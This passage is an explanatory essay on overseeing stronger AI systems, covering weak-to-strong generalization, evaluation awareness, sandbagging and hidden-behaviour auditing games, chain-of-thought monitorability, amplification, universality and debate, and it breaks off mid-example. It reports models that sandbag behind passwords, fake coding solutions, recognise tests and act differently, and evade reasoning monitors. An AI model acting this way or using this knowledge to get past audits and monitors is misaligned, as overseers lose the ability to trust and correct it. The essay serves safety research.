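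*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports these worries with theory. It derives limits on the student's errors and concludes that the supervisor must generalise well and have well-calibrated confidence, and that too much training on its labels does harm. A more hopeful result is that, under certain assumptions, a student can outperform its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. An overseer can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers, but she would still need a reason to believe the assumptions, because a student that is confidently wrong also disagrees with its supervisor.

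Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiments may be easier than the real problem. The student models were trained on a great deal of human writing, which included examples of good human performance on similar tasks, but no such examples of superhuman work exist. Future models will probably also have a detailed model of human judgement, which could make it easier for them to learn to predict what a human would say instead of what is true. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes in the experiments, which is encouraging, but that supervisor was a small model, and human mistakes may be easier for a large model to learn.

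### When a model can recognise a test

Behavioural evidence is also weaker if a model behaves differently in tests. A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which studies scheming, examined it with OpenAI in work from September 2025. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) compares early and late versions of a model from one experimental training run. Signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent in the early version to 20.6 percent in the late one. In some cases the model's written reasoning included speculation about what the scoring would reward. The increase was a side effect of ordinary capability training, since the run used reinforcement learning (training by reward) and included no training against scheming.

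The most important question is whether this awareness changes what models do. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when the researchers removed the awareness and decreased when they added it. If so, a model that behaves well in tests may behave worse in real use, and part of the apparent safety gain from a training method may come from the model getting better at spotting tests.

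Other experiments have found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted statements about being in a test into models' reasoning and found little effect on behaviour. But they studied models with publicly available weights, and inserting a statement may not have the same effect as the model recognising the test for itself. The review also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work, and the models then got better safety scores without ever mentioning that they were in a test.

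Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post by Apollo and OpenAI researchers on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes how a model might correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous instruction. By the end of capability training, some of the reasoning about such matters in the model they studied was so elaborate that the researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment test. An overseer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness just by assuming that the model is a little worse than its scores.

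She also cannot tell from the test results why a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers one model that has picked up fragile habits tied to the typical wording of tests, and another that strategically pursues different objectives inside and outside them. The two behave identically within the tests. Any regular difference between test questions and real ones is enough to create this problem.

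In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour in another model, Claude Opus 4.8, but still considered the trend worth watching. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

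### Looking inside the model

If a model can adapt its behaviour to a test, an overseer might hope to learn more from its internal workings. Researchers test methods for this in auditing games, in which one group plants something in a model and another tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 game in which three of four teams found the planted objective, which was to exploit flaws in the reward system.

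A later game went much worse for the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their true capabilities, a behavior called sandbagging. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on many tasks unless its input began with a secret password. Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and stopped doing so when the description of its tools was indented differently. The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

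The "blue team" of auditors had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes. These probes were simple programs that looked for signs of deception in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

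The probes did better than the other methods. Taylor and colleagues say the probes would have somewhat improved the blue team's predictions, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them much. The double negatives had set off false alarms, and the auditors had no good way to tell which alarms were real. They had this trouble even though the rules barred the red team from training its models specifically to fool the probes.

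In a second round, the blue team could also train the models. After seeing a single correct answer to one of the test questions, Cedar performed at its full level, and the blue team caught it. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues later found that this kind of training would have worked on Oak too, but it also improved some of the harmless models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it.

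This remedy is of little use for uncheckable work, because the auditors needed a correct answer to train the model on, and no one can be sure of having one for a task no one can check. Training on tasks where a model wasn't sandbagging did not restore its performance on tasks where it was. The game also had only one blue team, so the results don't show how often auditors would succeed in general. Real sandbagging might be harder to detect than the planted kind, or easier if the model reasoned about it in writing.

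Sheshadri and colleagues made audits easier to repeat by using an AI auditor instead of people. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated a model, then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary conversation alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 percent of audits. The best tool, which had another model write varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped with some models but did worse than the best conversational tools. On models trained most strongly against confessing, these tools made the auditor less successful on average.

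Part of the difficulty was interpreting the evidence. One model faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, and hid that it did this. A tool for inspecting the model's internals detected signals about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Another tool steered the model's internal state towards honesty, which often led it to admit to faults it didn't have.

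A more capable auditor may do better than Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. But the auditor could start from the fact that there was something to find. A real overseer has to consider that nothing may be wrong, and every false alarm makes her less able to trust the next alarm. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more gradually in training.

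Internal methods still have an important advantage when a model recognises a test, because they may reveal or change something the model doesn't mention. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

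Anthropic has tried something similar on a commercial model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, such as going along with harmful instructions. The experiment doesn't show why. Perhaps the model had been behaving well because it thought it was in a test. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises attempts at misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attempt.

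*Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for how often internal methods and written reasoning agree. In about 29 percent of transcripts, the internal evidence suggested that the model considered it might be in a test. Analysts also examined individual turns of conversation and found clear internal signs of awareness in 6.8 percent of them. Only 0.3 percent of turns had both these signs and a written mention of the suspicion, so anyone reading just the model's reasoning would have missed more than nine in ten of the cases the internal method found. In another 0.8 percent of turns, the model mentioned a suspicion but the internal method found no clear sign of it, which means the internal method missed most of the cases in which the model stated its suspicion.

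Anthropic considered the overall rate low enough that, with its other evidence, it still had a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model's behaviour. That may be right, but it is a judgement about one model, Mythos Preview. Carlsmith notes that a model that can manipulate its own internal states might be able to make these methods misleading too.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Developers have other models read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. Its monitorability is how well it lets them detect that misbehaviour. In a 2025 paper, several OpenAI researchers and their co-authors called this monitoring a valuable but "fragile" way to keep watch on AI agents, according to Gizmodo.

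On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and acknowledged that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without detection and sometimes carry out certain kinds of sabotage unnoticed. The model's more detailed safety report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and finds it at most output lengths. Forkast reports that a measure of the model's control over its chain of thought rose from 16.1 percent for Sol to 60.9 percent for Astra.

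OpenAI also gives reasons for reassurance. Most of the evasion happened when testers had told the model to evade, and the company found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. It therefore thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Its tests also found that Astra behaved better overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. This last result is hard to interpret because, if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less in that reasoning.

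A confession in the chain of thought is strong evidence of misbehaviour, but how much the absence of one should reassure an overseer depends on how likely a misbehaving model is to confess. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has sabotaged a piece of work, and the monitor never raises false alarms. If the reasoning would reveal sabotage nine times in ten, seeing nothing suspicious reduces her estimate to about 1 percent. If it would reveal sabotage only half the time, her estimate falls to about 5 percent. She sees the same clean text in both cases, so she can't interpret it without knowing how monitorable the model is, meaning how often its reasoning would reveal sabotage.

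The same applies when she looks for evaluation awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the rate at which models mention a test as only a lower bound on how often they recognise one. In June 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos 5 often showed evaluation awareness and reasoned about how it would be graded, but did not always put this into words. Outside researchers may also lack access to a model's reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026) leaves models out of this part of its analysis where their reasoning was unavailable or available only in summary, which was often the case.

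Future models may write out less of their reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed by reports that Astra uses "looped" transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. They mainly worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI says it is committed to keeping the chain of thought monitorable, but also that developers need auditing methods that don't depend on it.

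### If the model isn't scheming

Carlsmith argues that studying behaviour can be "extremely powerful" once we set scheming aside, even without much insight into a model's internals. Suppose a model has an ordinary flaw, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes. Experimenters can vary how confident the user sounds, how hard the questions are, or how the model is trained, and see how the flaw changes. They can then predict how the model will behave in a new situation and test the prediction. With enough such experiments, they might learn how far good behaviour extends beyond the tasks that people can grade.

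A schemer would make this evidence unreliable because it would choose its behaviour to influence the experimenters. It might solve the physics problems at levels 1 and 2 honestly so that they would trust its work at level 3. Running more experiments wouldn't help, since the schemer would behave well in those too. This is why Carlsmith thinks detecting and preventing scheming is an especially important part of process-focused evaluation.

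I find this argument convincing for flaws that show up whether or not anyone is checking.

The evidence is weaker for a model that adapts to its graders without having any hidden objective. The reasoning about what a test rewards that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied doesn't require a secret plan. A model that works carefully because it expects someone to check could be free of scheming and still do poor work where it expects no check. To trust its uncheckable work, an overseer would have to rule out both scheming and this dependence on checking.

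Experimenters could test for this by giving a model tasks that look uncheckable but whose answers they secretly have. If its work stayed as good as usual, that would be direct evidence about how it does work no one can check. The test works only if the model doesn't realise that the experimenters have the answers, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests.

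An overseer who can judge more of the work directly needs to rely less on generalisation. Carlsmith expects overseers to combine process evidence with scalable oversight, and to rely more on process evidence where scalable oversight gives a weaker signal.

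## How could amplification let a weaker overseer trust a stronger system?

Giving an overseer AI help is one way to let her judge more of a model's work directly. In amplification, she splits a hard question into easier ones, AI models answer those, and she combines their answers. Developers then train a model on the combined answers, and it becomes her helper for harder questions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call the repeated procedure iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Others call it iterated distillation and amplification, where "distillation" means training one model to give the combined answers directly.

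Amplification was proposed for tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A person can't do these tasks well alone, and can't take in enough information to judge how well a model does them. She could judge an economic policy by waiting to see how the economy grows, but each lesson would take years. She could reward the model for something easier to measure, such as how satisfied its users say they are, but then it might learn to manipulate the users.

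The procedure needs a person, H, and a model, X.

1. H receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help her answer it. A copy of X replies. She does this a fixed number of times, then writes her own answer to the original question.
2. The developers train X to give the same answer straight away, without the subquestions.
3. H receives a new question, and now has the improved X to help her.

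At first X replies at random, so H can answer only what she could have answered alone. X learns these easy answers. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. If all goes well, H and her helpers always do modestly better than X alone, so X can keep learning from them. To save H's time, the developers also train a second model to predict which subquestions she would ask and how she would combine the replies, and this model usually stands in for her.

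X has no outside score for how good an answer is, so the only standard is how H chooses her subquestions and combines the replies, which reflects her values as well as her knowledge.

In this version, X is an imitator. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls it imitative amplification and adds a safeguard in which H and her helpers inspect the model whenever its training target changes. In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, H uses her AI helpers to rate a new model's work. The developers train the new model to earn high ratings, and it then helps her rate the next one. A model trained this way can find answers H would never have thought of, but also answers that exploit mistakes in her ratings.

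### One question through two levels

Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. Human judgement may be far from the best possible here, and it takes about ten years to see how a system turned out. So H asks X which design is more useful, which costs less overall, and what could go wrong with each.

X can answer the question about overall cost in one step because H worked through that question in an earlier round. She asked X what each design would cost to build, what it would cost to maintain, and how to weigh costs now against costs later. She combined the replies into an answer, and X learned to give that answer directly. X had learned to estimate building costs in an even earlier round, when H asked it to find comparable projects and work out how this one differed.

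H therefore looks at only one level at a time. When she compares the designs, she sees a short answer about cost but not the comparable projects that the answer is based on. Her confidence in that answer has to come from how X learned to give it.

The splitting doesn't have to be efficient, because H still has something to teach X even if ten copies of X do only 10 percent better than one. Christiano and colleagues add that the copies are easier to manage than a human team, because they have no office politics or conflicting interests. This advantage disappears if the copies are scheming, since they could all pursue the same hidden objective in their answers.

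X also doesn't have to reason the way H did. It may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole, which can be much more efficient than solving the pieces separately. But even if H splits questions soundly, X may use a different method that isn't sound.

### Humans consulting copies of themselves

If training worked perfectly, X would behave like an enormous team of copies of H. Christiano calls the ideal version HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), he imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. If Hugh and each copy ask three questions, the tenth level down has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies.

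Nobody could build HCH, but imagining it lets researchers ask first whether such a team would give good answers, and then whether a trained network would copy the team faithfully.

A reader of Christiano's post objected that many different machines might fit the definition, including some weird ones. For example, if Hugh repeats whatever the machine tells him, then any answer the machine gives is the answer Hugh would give. A tree with a fixed number of levels avoids this problem because the people at the bottom have no machine and must think for themselves.

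### An early test on toy problems

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five problems whose answers they could calculate, including finding the shortest path through a network. A hand-written program played the part of H. In one problem, X saw a rule that moved each of 64 items to a new position, and had to work out where an item would be after many applications of the rule. To find where an item would be after 12 applications, H asked where it would be after 6, then where an item starting from that position would be after another 6. H received correct answers to the simplest questions, such as where an item goes after one application, and X answered the rest.

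The researchers compared amplification with training a model directly on correct answers. Amplification solved all five problems with at worst a modest slowdown, using about twice as much computation per question. Direct training required tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification consulted the program playing H only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the problem. Fewer consultations matter because a real H's time would be expensive, although the researchers expected realistic tasks to need far more of that time.

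The results show that X can learn from a group made up largely of its own copies, even though those copies start out giving random answers. Errors built up a little from level to level, because H needed several correct replies from the level below. If she needs four replies and each has an independent 99 percent chance of being right, all four will be right about 96 percent of the time.

However, the experiment did not test the assumption most in doubt, that people can split interesting real tasks into smaller ones. The researchers knew exactly how to split each problem, and they say their results provide no evidence on this question. They are optimistic mainly because human organisations often outperform individuals. But organisations employ experts who have spent years learning their field, and a team of people who each work briefly on one small question may include no such experts.

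### Knowing what the model knows

An overseer who is more capable than the model she trains may still lack information the model has. Suppose she asks for an original story and the model copies one from an obscure book. Even if she is the better judge of fiction, she may reward the copy because she hasn't read the book.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the general problem. A strong agent B wants a weaker agent A to take actions that are valuable by B's standards, so B rewards each action according to its estimate of that value. A's best way to earn reward is to do something valuable, unless it can foresee an error in B's estimates, in which case it may do better by exploiting the error. To prevent this, B has to know what A knows about its own actions, and being smarter overall doesn't guarantee that.

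In amplification, the overseer and her helpers must know everything the model has learned when they judge what it has done, but she doesn't have to predict what it will do.

### Christiano's universality condition

Christiano tried to state the requirement precisely in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). An overseeing process, such as H with her helpers, is universal if we consider it better informed than any computation it has to oversee.

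To compare the overseeing process's beliefs with the model's, we ask the process questions and take its answers as its beliefs. A model might not answer honestly, so Christiano counts every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. For example, we could infer from a chess program's moves that it expects Black to win a certain line of play. The comparison therefore includes things the model has worked out but doesn't report.

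We might want the process to be more accurate than the model about everything, but this is impossible. Even learning a true fact will make some of a person's estimates worse. Christiano therefore defines being better informed in terms of whom we would trust. The process epistemically dominates the model if

E[X | F(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | F(E1, E2)]

for every suitable X and F. The symbols mean the following:

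- X is any quantity that can't be infinitely large or small. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so its expected value is the probability of yes.
- E is our own expectation. It sets the viewpoint from which we compare the process and the model.
- E1 is the process's set of expectations, and E1[X] is its estimate of X.
- E2 is the set of expectations that we attribute to the model.
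- F(E1, E2) is a fact about the two sets of expectations, such as what each of them says about X. Christiano, who writes Φ instead of F, allows only facts that are simple to define and meet a technical condition, partly to avoid paradoxes of self-reference.
- The vertical bar means "given that".

In words, whatever we learn about the two sets of beliefs, our best estimate of X is what we expect the process's estimate to be. (Löb's theorem doesn't stand in the way, because the condition is about expectations and not proofs.)

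Suppose a model proposes a design for a computer, and X is 1 if the design contains a backdoor that an attacker could use. H and her helpers put the probability of a backdoor at 0.2. From the model's internals, we work out that the model puts it at 0.9. F is the fact that these are the two estimates. Given F, E1[X] is 0.2, so the right-hand side is 0.2. The condition requires the left-hand side, our own probability, to be 0.2 as well. This means we can't adopt the model's 0.9, average the two estimates to get 0.55, or keep the figure we had before.

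Most people would find it hard to settle on 0.2. The model designed the computer, so its 0.9 is alarming unless we think H and her helpers already know why the model gave that number and have good reason to discount it. If we suspected they had missed something, our own probability might rise to 0.6. The left-hand side would then be 0.6 and the right-hand side 0.2, so the process would not dominate the model. The process meets the condition only if we would expect it to find any backdoor the model knew about.

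No fixed process could dominate every computation, because a more sophisticated computation is always possible. Christiano therefore lets the process grow with the computation it oversees. He hopes, for instance, that an idealised version of HCH with a budget of kn could dominate one with a budget of n, for some constant k. The overseer would then need only a fixed multiple of the budget of the computation it oversees.

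A process that met the condition would solve informed oversight. Let U(a) be the true value of an action a, and let the process reward the action with its estimate, E1[U(a)]. Suppose the model chooses a over another action b because a earns the higher reward:

E1[U(a)] > E1[U(b)]

Take F to be the fact that the process gives these two estimates. By dominance, our own expectations must match them, so

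E[U(a) | F] > E[U(b) | F]

We too should expect *a* to be the better action, even if we could not have predicted the choice or evaluated it ourselves. In the copied story example, the model has the information that its text came from the book. The process would have that information too and would give the story a low reward.

The argument assumes that the model always chooses the action that would earn more reward. A model might do so throughout training and then behave differently in use, and the universality of the process alone does not prevent this.

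### Why the condition is hard to meet

Whether a process is universal depends on the viewpoint from which it is judged. If we know a fact that isn't available to the process, we shouldn't always adopt its estimates, so it isn't universal for us. Christiano accepts that engineers may trust a process that their users don't trust because they have different beliefs.

The condition is also only about what we expect. If the process dominates a model, we don't expect the model to trick it, but it still might. Christiano thinks this is good enough, because people's worry about AI rests on arguments that something bad will happen, and a technique that makes those arguments no longer apply removes the reason for worrying. His view is reasonable if the overseer is well informed. But a person who trusts the process too readily also satisfies the condition, just as an overconfident agent satisfies the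 main assumption of Theorem 3.

The viewpoint causes more trouble once developers try to protect H from manipulation. Christiano expects that people who receive arbitrarily complex inputs will sometimes behave badly, so he would show them only a restricted range of inputs. But H can then use less of what she knows, and the process no longer draws on everything we know. We could judge the process from an equally restricted viewpoint, but a reader asked why anyone should trust that viewpoint. Christiano replied that you should be fairly happy with an AI system if you would expect good results from it even knowing little chemistry. The system might cause a chemical disaster that you would have foreseen with more knowledge, but he thought you should not expect a safety problem overall. He expected a better definition to remove the difficulty.

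Universality must also cover heuristics that work for reasons nobody understands. Suppose a computation tries out many programs on labelled photographs, keeps one that labels them well and runs it on new photographs. We would trust this program because of its record, so the overseeing process needs to have any information the program extracts from a new photograph, even if nobody understands how the program works.

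It is fairly easy to learn that a program makes good predictions, but much harder to interpret everything else inside it. Christiano imagines a program that simulates every atom in a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. The simulation holds a lot of information about them, but only in terms of atoms, so the process has to find a translation. Christiano hopes finding one won't be much harder than finding the program was. He admits his reasoning about stranger kinds of program is speculative.

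He was less worried about agents that design other agents, the case MIRI studied. If program f designs program g, we trust g because we trust f and f has reasons to expect g to work. A process with all of f's knowledge also has those reasons and can use them to oversee g.

His discussion so far is mostly about idealised processes that can search perfectly for the best answer. Practical processes must rely on trained models, though they might also have access to the overseen model's training examples or tools for reading its internals. Christiano thought that none of the practical versions he listed were "plausibly universal without some additional mechanisms". An overseer who uses amplification today therefore can't assume that she knows everything her model knows. In the sandbagging game described earlier, auditors classified only one of five models correctly, even though they could examine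 the models' internals.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In 2018, MIRI published Yudkowsky's objections to amplification with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky first argued that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He compared amplification to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole converses in Chinese. He pictured a bureaucracy of such people, who each work for a day and see only part of the work. If the bureaucracy understands something that none of its members do, he argued, their good intentions can't guide what it does with that understanding.

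Christiano agreed that aligned agents could together form a system that optimises for the wrong thing, which he sees as the cause of misalignment. He wants to start with weak agents that don't optimise for the wrong thing, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. He also agreed that amplification fails if agents can't become more capable without harmful optimisation.

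Yudkowsky doubted that they could. He asked how people who can learn algebra in a day, but not calculus, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses second derivatives, which measure how quickly a slope changes. He knew of no simple metaphor that would explain the method well enough for someone without calculus to build anything with it. He expected the group to succeed only by blindly operating some larger program, which leads back to his first objection. Christiano thought their disagreement was about how far thinking can be split up, and he wanted to test this on simpler tasks. His toy experiments, published later that year, could not settle the question because a program did the splitting.

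Christiano offered AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, as a model for amplification. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo had a clear external test of success, whether it won. A group of people answering questions has only its own opinion of whether its answers are improving. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as she likes, but he expected people to reach good enough answers that way.

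Their discussion of imitation matters most for trust. People can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. Yudkowsky was excited by the idea that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would add no hidden behavior of this kind, because the person wouldn't. But he thought that a system would have to be far more capable than a person to imitate them exactly, and would therefore already be dangerous. An inexact imitation that passed human inspection might still have any hidden behavior that people can't detect.

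Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He hoped to use informed oversight to catch hidden extras and other methods to prevent bad behaviour in rare situations. If someone showed that either goal was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

Language models have since weakened part of Yudkowsky's case. They imitate human writing inexactly and did useful work well before they had the superhuman abilities he thought good imitation would require. But developers also train these models with rewards, which makes hidden extras a problem again. And useful answers from a single model don't show that a huge bureaucracy of copies would stay aligned.

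Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could produce a powerful aligned AI only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence, but he still recommended funding Christiano's work. Christiano accepted that the difficulties were real but thought other approaches faced them too. He described work on tiling agents and similar theory as "procrastinating on the key difficulties".

### Can a team absorb insight it lacks?

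The forum post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* illustrates Yudkowsky's doubt about ability with the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who compiled nearly 3,900 results and was famous for flashes of insight he couldn't explain. Mathematicians have since proved almost all of his claims, so explicit step-by-step reasoning can verify such results. But the post's author knew of no later mathematician who reasoned in his style. If an AI system found theorems through similar intuitions, a team exchanging written explanations might never reproduce them.

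A commenter on the post guessed that HCH would have to take the theorem-finding program apart, learn why it works and then reason in the same way. This could take far more effort than running the program, because the team might first have to develop a new theory, but universality allows only a modest increase. Another commenter replied that, for some purposes, the team might reject any computation it can't understand within its budget. That would be safer, but it would rule out methods like Ramanujan's, even when they work.

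Christiano's condition may not require the team to have Ramanujan's intuitions. The team can learn from experience that a method works, as with the program that labels photographs. If the program's theorems have always held up, the team can reasonably expect the next one to be true without knowing how the program found it. The track record is less helpful if the same intuitions also bear on questions that no one has checked, or if the program gives true answers only to earn trust. The team then needs to know what is happening inside the program. For a theorem, the team could ask for a proof instead, but H has no equivalent of a proof for the transport plan.

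## What does a judge have to trust in a debate between stronger systems?

In amplification, H has to think of useful subquestions herself, and nobody has a reason to tell her when a reply is wrong. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing answers before a weaker judge, and developers train them to win, so each has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method after trying to understand amplification better. The simplest version has these rules:

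1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may choose the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss.

Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it until Alice points out that his passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska.

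The judge hears only one of the lines of argument that bear on the choice. He can still learn something about the others, because each debater picked the strongest reply available. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go players is better by watching one game and counting the score.

Developers need debates only during training. Afterwards they can stop at step 2 and use the model's answer.

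### How one step can settle a question

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add, and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check every number.

1. Alice must divide her total between the numbers below 8 and the numbers from 8 to 15. She says 4 and 3. Bob disputes the 3.
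2. She divides the 3 into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
3. She divides the two into one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the last claim.
4. She says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes the claim about 15.

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. Until then he only had to check that her totals added up. A false total can't be the sum of two true ones, so at each stage Alice had at least one false total to defend. If she had said six, all her totals could have been true, and Bob would have had no false total to attack. For a range of a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 splits and still end with a check on one number.

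The judge could distrust both Alice and Bob, but he relied on Bob's ability to find the false half each time. If Bob had disputed the claim that there are four primes below 8, Alice could have defended it honestly and won with a false total.

### What a weak judge could settle in theory

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than a fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and asked which questions it could settle.

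Working alone, the judging algorithm can settle only questions in P, which are quick to solve. If one powerful AI system gives it an answer with supporting evidence, it can settle questions in NP, whose answers are quick to check but may be hard to find, like a completed sudoku. With two debaters who play perfectly and make a polynomial number of statements, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

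The proof writes a debate as a logical formula. Alice can be sure of winning if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Here q is the question, x₀, x₁ and so on are the statements, and H is the judge's verdict. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". So the formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, for every reply from Bob, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge rules for her. By a textbook theorem, any PSPACE question can take this form if we choose the right judge.

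Amplification can, in theory, solve the same class of problems. Debate's advantage is that it can work even when no human could think of the right subquestions, because the debaters find them.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It shows that a weak judge doesn't have to limit the answers, but not that real debaters would debate well enough.

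### What takes the place of trust in the debaters

The proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the winning strategy and the judge doesn't need to know anything about either debater's character. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. In the debates, two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The liar couldn't misreport a pixel but could choose misleading ones. The honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time when the liar had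 to commit to one digit in advance, and 74.4 percent when it didn't. Honesty therefore had an advantage, but much of it came from requiring the liar to commit. The debaters chose pixels by searching through possible games with full access to the judge, so the experiment didn't test whether training would lead to honest play.

Training might fail even if honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, after which one can win by lying again. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, or one may tell lies that the other can't refute. Developers can match their strength by using the same network for both. But if developers reward both debaters for seeming honest, the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. Making one side's win the other's loss discourages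 this, but only if the debaters are trying to win, and a scheming model might have other goals.

The judge also has to get the last step right. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a debater could exploit this. The last step may also contain terms the judge doesn't know. He may still be able to follow its logic. For example, if he accepts that all glorps are fleems and all fleems are blue, he can see that a glorp is blue. But he may miss an error that depends on what the words mean. Some questions are hard to reduce to a single disputed point because they require weighing many pieces of weak evidence together. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who successfully argues that a question is too hard to answer, because they consider honest ignorance harmless and successful lies potentially disastrous.

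### Arguments with an error no one can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano later tried debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe several dishonest tactics and the rules they introduced to stop them. For example, a debater could use a vague word and decide later what it meant. They therefore allowed cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the moment it made the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate went on, so it can't adjust its meaning to suit. (When the debaters were people, a teammate could stand in for the copy.)

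They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long cases for a false conclusion where both debaters know there is an error but neither can find it.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far beyond any known method. A dishonest debater who wants to claim that it is prime picks a number X and argues:

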